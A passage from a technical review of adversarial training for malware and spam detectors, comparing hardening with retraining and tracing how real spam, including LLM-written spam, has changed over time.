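| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 28.6 | 26.3 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 36.0 | 33.8 |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |

(The last four detectors are neural networks that differ in how they learn.)

On average, hardening lowers scores by 5.6 points in the first month but raises them by 2.8 points over three years. Benfield and colleagues found a similar pattern in email and reviews, with losses in early years and gains later. The benefit depends on the detector. The random forest loses 1.5 points at first and gains 8.3 later, whereas the linear SVM, the closest to the classifiers in the email games, loses 8 points at first and shows no gain later.

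McFadden and colleagues suggest that the additional malware variants help most detectors generalise. A change in the threshold could have a similar effect. Flagging an app raises the F-measure, on average, if the app's probability of being malware exceeds half the current score, or about 13.5% here. A 50% threshold is therefore much too high for this measure, and retraining on extra malware without extra harmless apps would lead a detector to flag more apps.

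The gain also looks modest next to the effect of labelling. McFadden and colleagues count an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs flag it. When they required four, the share of 2022 malware that detectors missed fell from 63.8% to 46.9%. The two-program rule probably also contributes to the gap between the three-year scores here and the much higher ones in the ELSA competition.

#### Updating the detector instead

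A detector in use can be updated over the three years. McFadden and colleagues also tested detectors that they updated every month with the labels of 400 recent apps, chosen from those the detector was least certain about. The following table shows the results against an attacker that learned its strategy in the training year and did not adapt afterwards.

| Training | F-measure over three years | Altered malware that escapes |
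|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Standard, updated monthly | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardened once | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, updated monthly | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Hardened and updated monthly | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Monthly updates raise the three-year score by 23 points, about eight times as much as hardening does, but they barely help against the simulated attack, which hardening stops almost completely. Hardening's small gain on later malware indicates that most of the change in malware over time is unlike the changes the simulated attacker makes to files. Otherwise, a detector that stops this attacker should also do much better on later malware.

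Some of those other forms may still be attempts to avoid detection. *LAMDA* (2025) is a collection of more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. It attributes drift partly to changes in developers' habits and in the Android system, but calls malware authors' changing strategies the most significant cause. A malware author can write a new program or hide parts of an old one, while the simulated attacker in McFadden and colleagues' study only adds harmless material to existing malware.

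The same problem affects the email games. The modelled sender rewrites old messages, so equilibrium training can prepare a classifier for later spam only as far as later spam resembles rewritten old spam. The malware results make it doubtful that later malware resembles altered old malware, but they are not direct evidence about spam, where small changes to a template may account for more of the drift.

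### Working files and the features an attacker has to keep

In the study of randomised prediction games, the attacks on PDF detectors changed only feature values. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017), Tong and colleagues examine whether a detector trained against such simplified attacks also withstands attacks that produce working malicious PDF files.

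Training on feature-space attacks worked for PDF malware detectors that use a file's content but had limited effect for those that use its internal structure. Tong and colleagues identified "conserved" features, which an attacker cannot change in isolation without breaking the file's malicious function. Accounting for these features in the attack model significantly improved both types of detector.

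The prediction games contain no such features, since changing any word by the same amount incurs the same penalty. A short calculation, which is not from any of the papers, shows what they would change. Give each feature j its own factor dⱼ in the data generator's penalty:

ρ₊₁ · ½ Σⱼ dⱼ (ẋⱼ − xⱼ)²

With linear loss, every score then falls by

κ = (1/ρ₊₁) Σⱼ wⱼ² / dⱼ

A conserved feature has an infinite dⱼ, so its term disappears. In the earlier five-word example, with ρ₊₁ = 4, the squared weights add up to 4 and κ is 1. If the sender cannot give up *pills*, which has a weight of 1, κ drops to 0.75. The learner could then double the weight of *pills* without increasing κ, whereas in the original game this would raise κ from 1 to 1.75.

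Under linear loss, a free intercept would still absorb the whole shift, so conserved features would not change the weights. With a logistic sender, the learner would have a reason to keep the weights of replaceable words small and rely more on conserved ones, so the sender model would do more than move the threshold. But someone has to know which features the sender must keep, and the features necessary for fraud may change from year to year.

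Tong and colleagues also report that detectors trained on feature-space attacks resisted a variety of real attacks better than detectors tuned to one specific real attack. Training on abstract, somewhat unrealistic changes may therefore prepare a detector for unexpected attacks better than training on a single realistic attack.

### When unrealistic training helps

Later studies disagree about how often this happens. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi and colleagues studied text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. They concluded that unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, can harden a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. According to the summary in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (2024),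 by Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, malware detectors trained on unrealistic examples were less robust than those trained on realistic ones.

Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors to find out which conditions matter. They used two collections of about 150,000 and 323,000 apps, two sets of features, and three types of classifier: a deep neural network, a linear SVM and a decision tree. For training, they used two feature-space attacks and two realistic attacks, which stay within the limits of working apps. They tested every detector against both realistic attacks, one with full knowledge of the detector and one that could only query it.

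Training on one realistic attack often protected only against that attack. Robust accuracy is the share of altered malware that the detector still catches, and the figures here count only what hardening added. With the DREBIN features, a neural network trained on the full-knowledge attack reached a robust accuracy of 63.6% against the same attack, but only 0.3% against the query-only attack. After training on one of the unrealistic attacks, it reached 59.3% against the full-knowledge attack and 48.4% against the query-only attack. The unrealistic attack therefore prepared this network better for an unknown opponent, as Tong and colleagues had found for PDFs.

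Many of the hardened neural networks did worse against the query-only attack than against an attacker who knew the detector completely, because the two attacks can make different changes to an app. The Stackelberg and minimax-robust learners train against an adversary who sees the classifier. This prepares them for a less informed adversary only if the training included every change that adversary can make.

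#### The loss on unaltered apps

The effect of hardening on performance on unaltered apps varied widely between classifiers. The table gives F-measures in percent for the smaller collection. In this test, DREBIN has 10,000 features, mostly zero, while the compact set has 379.

| Features | Classifier | Standard | Strong unrealistic attack | Weaker unrealistic attack | Full-knowledge realistic attack |
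|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Neural network | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| DREBIN | Linear SVM | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| DREBIN | Decision tree | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Compact | Neural network | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Compact | Linear SVM | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |
| Compact | Decision tree | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |

The neural network's F-measure barely drops, while the linear SVM's drops by up to 19.5 points. A linear classifier has a single weight per feature, so it cannot adapt to altered malware in one region without changing its decisions everywhere else. Training on realistic changes lowers the SVM's F-measure by about 1 point or less. The F-measure does not show how much of the larger drops comes from false alarms.

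Bostani and colleagues advise against training linear models on unrealisable examples. The equilibrium-trained learners in the email experiments are linear models with sparse binary features, and they train on unrealisable emails that have fractions of words added or removed. The modelled sender changed an average of about 54 words per spam email in the service provider's collection, which is within the range of 25 to 100 feature changes used for this table.

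But the losses in the email simulation were much smaller, at most 3.3 points of F-measure against a passive sender. One likely reason is that the modelled sender stops when the gain from further changes no longer outweighs their drawbacks, while the attacker in adversarial training uses its whole allowance if doing so harms the detector. If so, modelling those drawbacks helps, because it limits how much performance the learner gives up when nobody attacks. The classes, features and regularisation also differ, so the comparison only suggests this explanation.

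*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, by Lucas, Pai and colleagues, studied detectors that read the bytes of a program file directly. According to Bostani and colleagues, training these detectors on unrealistic attacks made them adequately robust but significantly reduced their performance on unaltered files.

Bostani and colleagues did not measure drift. They split each collection at random within classes and deliberately reduced differences over time to isolate the effect of the attacks. Some of their results also depend strongly on settings. For example, a hardened decision tree's robust accuracy fell from 58.1% to 18.8% when the number of changes allowed in training and attack rose from 50 to 55, then rose to 49.2% at 60 changes. A developer who does not know how many changes attackers will make could easily pick the wrong value, as with the change penalty in the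 email games.

Training on realistic examples is also slow. An unrealistic example takes less than a tenth of a second to generate, while a working altered app can take more than 200 seconds. Even with a shortcut that reduces this to about one second, a single pass through the training data can take around 15 hours. Simplified attack models such as x + τw are therefore more practical, provided they prepare the detector for the right changes.

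### Changes that the training left out

McFadden and colleagues ran the most direct test of what happens when the attacker has options the defender did not foresee. They hardened detectors against an attacker that could use only half of the available changes. An attacker limited to that half got 8.7% of its malware past the hardened detectors. An attacker that could use all of the changes got 91.3% past them, not far below its success rate against detectors with no hardening.

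In prediction-game terms, the defender had assigned an infinite penalty to changes that actually carried none. This is a far bigger mistake than the noisy penalty estimates in Hardt and colleagues' simulation, where the assumed direction of low-penalty changes was off by 23 degrees. Real defenders may not overlook half of the changes available to attackers, but attackers have every reason to look for the ones defenders miss.

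Protection also weakened when the attacker searched the same set of options differently. Detectors hardened with an older attack let through 35.6% of the malware altered by that attack and 62.4% of the malware altered by McFadden and colleagues' new attack. Hardening with the older attack did not help the linear SVM, which still let through nearly all altered malware. Detectors hardened with the new attack let through 9.9% of the malware altered by that attack and 16.3% of the malware altered by the older one. McFadden and colleagues attribute this improvement to the variety of altered files their attacker produces while it is still learning.

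The modelled response in the email games is much less varied, since the learner sees only one altered version of each email and every email is moved along the weight vector. An equilibrium-trained learner might therefore resemble the detectors that were robust only against a narrow attack. This inference is indirect, because the email games have a different attacker and none of the malware studies includes an equilibrium-trained learner.

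### What a direct test would need

McFadden and colleagues test an attacker that has no access to the detector's scores. It receives a reward for getting an app through and a penalty for every change and every failed attempt, so it has a reason to stop early, like the sender in a prediction game. But for hardening, they use a version of the attacker that has the scores and no such penalties. Hardening the same detectors with each version would show whether penalising the attacker improves performance on later malware or reduces the loss on unaltered apps.

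A researcher could also enter a Nash-trained or Stackelberg-trained learner in a test like the ELSA competition, which has timestamped apps, a realistic share of malware and a limit on false alarms. The limit would stop a learner from winning just by flagging more apps. The comparison would also need a standard learner with its threshold set to the same false-alarm rate.

Computing time is an obstacle for the Nash game, because 75,000 training apps would add about 5.6 billion unknowns even after Brückner and colleagues' compression. The Stackelberg game adds only one unknown per app, so it is the more practical candidate, although its advantage on email shrank as the training samples grew.

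## How real spam senders have changed their mail

The time-ordered email tests support the game model only if spammers changed their mail roughly as its equations predict, so that later messages resemble altered versions of old ones. No sender in the four collections ever faced the tested classifiers, so the spammers were at best avoiding other filters that gave similar weights to the same words.

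### Why later mail differs from earlier mail

Later mail can differ in its share of spam as well as in its products and topics. Fawcett (2003), in *“In vivo” spam filtering*, argued from several data sets that this share changes significantly over time. He knew of no personal mail arranged by date to use alongside the public spam collections. Later experimenters often filled this gap by combining mail from separate sources.

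Some of the shift in proportions may be a response to filters. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues (2009) describe spammers who recruit botnets to send ever more messages to maintain their profits. If a filter that blocked 90% of a sender's mail improves to 95%, the sender has to send twice as many messages to reach the same number of inboxes. The data generator in the prediction games cannot increase its volume this way because it can only alter the messages it already has.

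How researchers assemble a collection can introduce changes that no sender made. Cormack (2006) explains in *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* that the organisers of the English TREC 2006 collection took legitimate mail from the web and added spam from May 2006. They then altered the spam headers so that each message seemed to have arrived in the same period as a legitimate one. A spam email dated 2001 in this collection is therefore almost certainly from 2006.

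This undermines the yearly email results of Benfield and colleagues, who used messages from the 2006 and 2007 TREC collections that are dated as early as 1993. If they sorted the mail by those dates, nearly all the spam in their test years up to 2006 came from a single month, so the steady decline in logistic regression's performance over those years must have a cause other than changes in spam, such as changes in legitimate mail. The Amazon review results are unaffected.

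The Chinese TREC collection of the same year combined mailing-list messages with spam from a trap, as the Mailinglist collection does. Cormack found it quite easy to classify, even though the organisers had removed structural differences between the two sources. This is consistent with the suspicion that F-measures on the Mailinglist collection are high partly because its spam and legitimate mail come from separate sources.

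### Ten quarters of spam beside legitimate mail

Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, tested directly whether spam becomes more like legitimate mail. They used about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006, with the spam again from Bruce Guenter's trap. They counted how often each of more than 250,000 words occurred in each email, then reduced these counts to 20 features by singular value decomposition, which finds the combinations of words that account for most of the variation between messages. For each quarter from January 2001 to July 2003, they averaged each feature separately for spam and legitimate mail.

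They plot one of the 20 features. Its average for spam moved towards the average for legitimate mail almost without reversal, while the legitimate average hardly changed. They report that the other features behaved in much the same way and that other periods look very similar.

The game predicts this direction, since the modelled sender also makes spam look more legitimate. However, a change of products could produce the same curve. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a feature mostly reflects the words *pills* and *pharmacy*, and averages 0.9 in spam and 0.1 in legitimate mail. If a third of the spammers switch to mortgages and stop using those words, the spam average falls to about 0.63, even though nobody has reworded an advertisement to evade a filter. The new mortgage words should then push some other feature away from legitimate mail. The report that all 20 features behaved alike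 counts against this explanation, but it is hard to say how strongly without the other 19 curves.

Averages also cannot show whether individual spammers adapted or whether more careful spammers replaced crude ones who gave up. The effect on a filter is the same either way, but the difference matters for the game-theoretic model, which assumes that the data generator modifies old messages and so leaves out newcomers who send different ones.

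This mail is probably the same as the Mailinglist collection used in the original tests, since the two match closely in size, dates, vocabulary and origin. If so, the evidence is not independent of those tests. At most, the ten quarters confirm that spam in one of the four collections changed in a suitable direction. They provide no evidence about the service provider's mail, where the gains from equilibrium training were clearest.

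### Which tricks spammers dropped

Researchers can also observe spammers by using old filters, because each release reflects what its developers knew at the time. In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) ran six releases of SpamAssassin from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam emails from the same trap. SpamAssassin is an open-source filter with several hundred rules, each of which detects one trick, such as a deliberate misspelling of "Viagra". The filter adds up the scores of the rules that match.

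The new rules in each filter release except the newest matched less and less spam after the release date. A rule against invalid Outlook message numbers matched 23% of spam before its release and 1% afterwards. For a rule against subject lines in capital letters, the share fell from 13% to 1%. Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers notice when a filter detects a tactic and then use that tactic less.

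Some of this decline would occur even if no spammer noticed the rules. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its most popular will usually become rarer anyway. Tricks that hide text with HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails, began to decline at the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin's rules against them came out. Other filters may have caught them earlier, or spammers may have switched to other tricks for unrelated reasons.

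Guerra and colleagues list ten spam tricks that persisted or spread after detection. Five of them concern the name that the sending computer gives for itself when it contacts the receiving mail server. A spammer who works through hijacked home computers can't easily change those names, but can stop writing in capitals at once. Real changes therefore seem to differ greatly in how hard they are for the sender to make, unlike the changes in the prediction games.

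Calton Pu and Steve Webb sorted SpamAssassin's tests by whether the spam tricks they detect died out, persisted or followed no simple pattern. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) repeated this analysis on 169,274 spam emails that reached South African mail servers over about five years.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
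| No simple pattern | 39% | 18% |

Both studies find that about half of the tricks died out, but Pu and Webb did not publish their definitions, so Irwin and Friedman had to write their own. Irwin and Friedman also count tricks that were always rare as having died out, which inflates their total.

#### Many senders instead of one

Some spammers do not update their methods. Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which filter releases caught them, and one group was "classical" spam that every release recognised fairly well. This group still made up about 20% of spam at the end of the period. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders use outdated software or still believe in their old methods, and they criticise models with a single evolving adversary. They also warn that a filter that follows the newest spam may let old spam back in.

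This warning applies less to equilibrium-trained learners than to filters that lose the ability to catch old spam. The modelled sender lowers the score of every spam email, so if a linear classifier still blocks the altered version, it also blocks the original, which scores higher. Spammers who still use old methods therefore don't get through more easily. But the more of them there are, the less often the extra caution helps, and the provider still has to accept the false alarms it causes.

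### New products and long jumps

The rules describe how spammers build their messages, but a bag-of-words classifier depends more on the messages' topics, which have changed abruptly. Wang, Irani and Pu (2013), in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, studied 5.1 million emails from Guenter's trap, dated 1998 to 2013. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and named the ten topics by hand. Business offers dominated until 2004. After that the leading topic changed repeatedly, from software to adult products, free goods, medicines and finally fake messages about the recipient's accounts.

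The language of spam also changed. The most common terms in June 1998 came from an advertisement for dental plans, while those in June 2008 included *dass*, *kinder*, *angst* and *euro*. *Dass* is German for "that", so its more likely source is a wave of German advertising, though Wang and colleagues take it for the name of a military defence system.

Mail that users received shows similar jumps. *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite, 2004) describes a collection produced by a hundred thousand Hotmail volunteers, who labeled random samples of their own mail. According to notes on an Apache wiki from a talk by Hulten, the share of spam selling Viagra and similar products doubled from 17% to 34% between 2003 and 2004, while graphic pornography fell from 13% to 7%. The average number of tricks per message rose from 1.33 to 1.73, so spammers were responding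 to filters and changing their products at the same time.

The game's change penalty practically rules out such jumps. Suppose a spammer replaces a 60-word advertisement for pills with a 60-word stock tip that shares none of its words. With binary features, the squared distance is 120. At ρ₊₁ = 8, the value used for Nash logistic regression, the penalty is 8 × ½ × 120 = 480. If the old advertisement scored 5, the sender's logistic loss was only about 5, so no improvement in delivery could offset the penalty. A real spammer makes the change to promote a new product, and writes the new text once and sends it to everyone.

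Equilibrium training may still help with such mail, but for a different reason. A classifier has learned no useful weights for the distinctive words of a new product, so its decision depends on ordinary words that occur in all kinds of mail. If training has shifted the weights of those words towards "spam", the classifier will tend to block unfamiliar messages. Blocking them is often correct where most later mail is spam, as in the original collections, but it also stops legitimate messages on new subjects.

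Some evidence suggests that spam changes slowly. Guerra and colleagues describe a 2004 analysis by Terry Sullivan of how SpamAssassin's rules matched 2,500 spam emails. One stable dimension captured 70% of the information and a changing one only 16%, so Sullivan concluded that the volatility of spam is a myth. His sample was small, and the rules were designed to recognise spam in general, so their matches should vary less than the words of particular advertisements.

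Three of these studies also depend on the same spam trap. Guenter attributed a 2006 surge in the trap's volume to a single catch-all address, which received mostly duplicates and which he later switched off. Changes in the mail such a trap receives therefore don't always reflect changes in what spammers send to everyone else.

### Spam written by language models

Rewording a message used to take a person some time, but large language models (LLMs) can do it in seconds, and spammers now use them widely. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) estimate that an LLM wrote at least 51% of the spam in their data by April 2025. For business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, the figure was 14%.

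The researchers could not know whether a person or an LLM had written any particular email. They did know that almost nobody used an LLM for email before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, so a detector that flags an older message is nearly always wrong. They calibrated three detectors on these older messages and on emails they had generated with LLMs, then applied them to later mail. All three showed a steady rise in LLM-written email. The published shares come from the most precise detector, which rarely flags human-written email but probably misses some LLM text, so they are reported as "at least" a given percentage.

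The estimate has two weak points. The emails are messages detected by the products of Barracuda, a security company that took part in the research, so they exclude spam that got past its filters, which would be the most useful for studying evasion. The emails also span February 2022 to April 2025, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), and a detector's error rate on mail from 2022 may not hold for mail from 2025, because human spammers also change their style.

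Hao and colleagues found signs that attackers use LLMs to polish their emails and to produce several versions of the same message. Shein (2025), in *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*, reports that attackers make fewer typing and grammar errors and compare different wordings to see which works best. Polishing fits the direction the game predicts, because it removes features that distinguish spam from ordinary business mail. Comparing wordings resembles probing a filter before choosing a template, although the attackers may also be testing what recipients click on.

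The game predicts the size of the changes much less well. Replacing fifty words with an LLM takes about the same effort as replacing five, so the sender's effort is closer to a fixed amount per rewritten message than to a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Under a fixed penalty, a spammer either leaves a message alone or rewrites all of it. The game instead predicts many small changes along the weight vector, and lowering ρ₊₁ would only make them larger.

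If a game gets the direction of spammers' changes wrong, the error matters to a linear classifier only as far as it affects the score. If an LLM replaces suspicious words with others that the filter also associates with spam, the score hardly changes. If the replacements are new to the filter, a spam email that scored 5 and one that scored 1 may both end near zero. In the game with linear loss, every score falls by the same amount, so training on it would prepare the filter for the wrong pattern of score changes.

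Some parts of a message remain hard to change. Kaspersky, another security company, noted in its 2015 spam review that spammers can easily vary the text but have to include the address of the site they want people to visit. They hid these addresses in many ways and often used a site for only one mailing. A filter can therefore rely on the presence of some kind of link, but not on a list of known addresses.

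The meaning is also fairly stable. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), an analysis of scam text messages posted on Reddit, found that more than 95% resembled one another in content but not in sentence structure. The analysis cannot separate LLM-written messages from human ones, so it does not show that LLMs caused the variety in sentence structure. Rewording should still harm meaning-based features less than word features, as the BERT experiments on product reviews also suggested.

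### Filters that keep learning

Mail providers do not have to predict any of these changes years in advance. They can collect new labelled mail and train again. The spam track of TREC, the series of evaluations run by NIST, tested filters in this way from 2005. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) describes the procedure:

1. The test program gives the filter the next message in order of arrival.
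2. The filter returns a decision and a score for how likely the message is to be spam.
3. The program tells the filter the correct label, and the filter may learn from it.

By the 5,000th message, a filter has had the chance to learn from the previous 4,999. Cormack and Lynam (2007), in *Online supervised spam filter evaluation*, tested eleven variants of six open-source filters this way on 49,086 messages that one person received over eight months.

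TREC mainly measured the area above the ROC curve, so its results don't depend on the threshold, unlike those of the original time-ordered tests.

Virus Bulletin (2007) lists three filters with top performance in 2006: a soft-margin perceptron from Tufts University, a filter based on data compression, and OSBF-Lua. None of them models a sender. *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track* (Sculley and Wachman, 2007) reports good results with an SVM that learned continually from a sliding window of recent messages. An SVM was also one of the baselines that Nash training clearly beat, but that SVM was trained on 400 emails and then not updated for up to seven years.

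The experiment by Colbaugh and colleagues has the same limitation. They trained a game-based filter once, on 2,000 emails, and tested it on email from the following four years. Its accuracy hardly fell, while the accuracy of a naive Bayes filter, which treats words as independent evidence, fell substantially. Their adversary adds the same vector to every email, chosen to maximise the learner's loss minus a penalty on the vector's length, so the filter is closer to a minimax-robust learner than to a Nash-trained one. Naive Bayes was also a weak baseline, since by 2007 logistic regression and SVMs could halve the spam that got past it.

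Colbaugh and colleagues present the result as a way to avoid frequent retraining, which they call expensive. The computing itself already took little time, since a provider in 2007 could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour. If Nash training took 150 times as long, as it could in the experiments on small samples, the same job would take about six days.

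A provider choosing between the two methods needs to know whether equilibrium training improves on a standard filter that it retrains regularly. Retraining uses the changes senders have actually made, whatever their reasons, and requires no value for ρ₊₁. It may also remove much of the benefit of equilibrium training. On reviews and malware, the gains from preparing for an adversary appeared late, after losses or ties in the first periods, and a filter replaced every few weeks may not be in use long enough for those gains to appear.

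The provider could retrain an equilibrium-trained learner just as often, so a fair test would update both learners on the same schedule and with the same labels. The TREC 2007 collection and the TREC testing software are publicly available. The collection's three months of mail would be enough for such a test, although that period was too short to show much drift in a classifier trained only once.

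### When labels arrive too late

Real users do not label each message the moment it arrives. The original test procedure assumed they did, and Cormack (2007), in *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, calls such a user idealised. The 2006 evaluation added tests in which the filter received labels only after an average of 500 to 1,000 further messages, to represent several days of mail. With a few exceptions, filters did worse than with immediate labels. A team from Humboldt University in Berlin got excellent results in several of the delayed tests with a filter trained beforehand on a large amount of other mail, so a provider can make up for some of the delay without predicting what senders will do.

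How much a delay in retraining matters depends on how long a spam campaign lasts. If a spammer sends a new template at a steady rate for ten hours and the provider has a retrained filter after two, the new filter can still act on 80% of the messages. If labels take three days to arrive, the campaign is over before the filter can be retrained. Anticipating the new template could be valuable in the hours before a retrained filter is ready, if the template is a modest revision of an old one.

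LLMs may lengthen the time that filters take to catch up with new spam. When every copy is worded differently, a word-based filter learns less about the rest from a label for one copy. Personalised fraud is even harder to filter, because each message may go to only one person. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports an experiment with 7,700 participants in which LLM-written phishing emails tailored to the recipient got almost three times the click rate of generic ones, at minimal extra cost per message. Modelling the sender's behaviour could help more than retraining against such fraud, but the model would have to describe senders who write a new message for each victim.

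Some messages are never labeled. If the missing labels are random, the effect is the same as having a smaller training set, as Cormack argued in the 2006 overview, but user reports are not a random sample. People rarely look through their spam folders, so a provider that relies on their reports learns more about the spam it missed than about the legitimate mail it wrongly blocked. A filter retrained on those reports can then repeat the same false alarms for months. Hotmail avoided this problem by using random samples. Cormack (2007) added a test with partial feedback in *TREC 2007 Spam Track Overview*.
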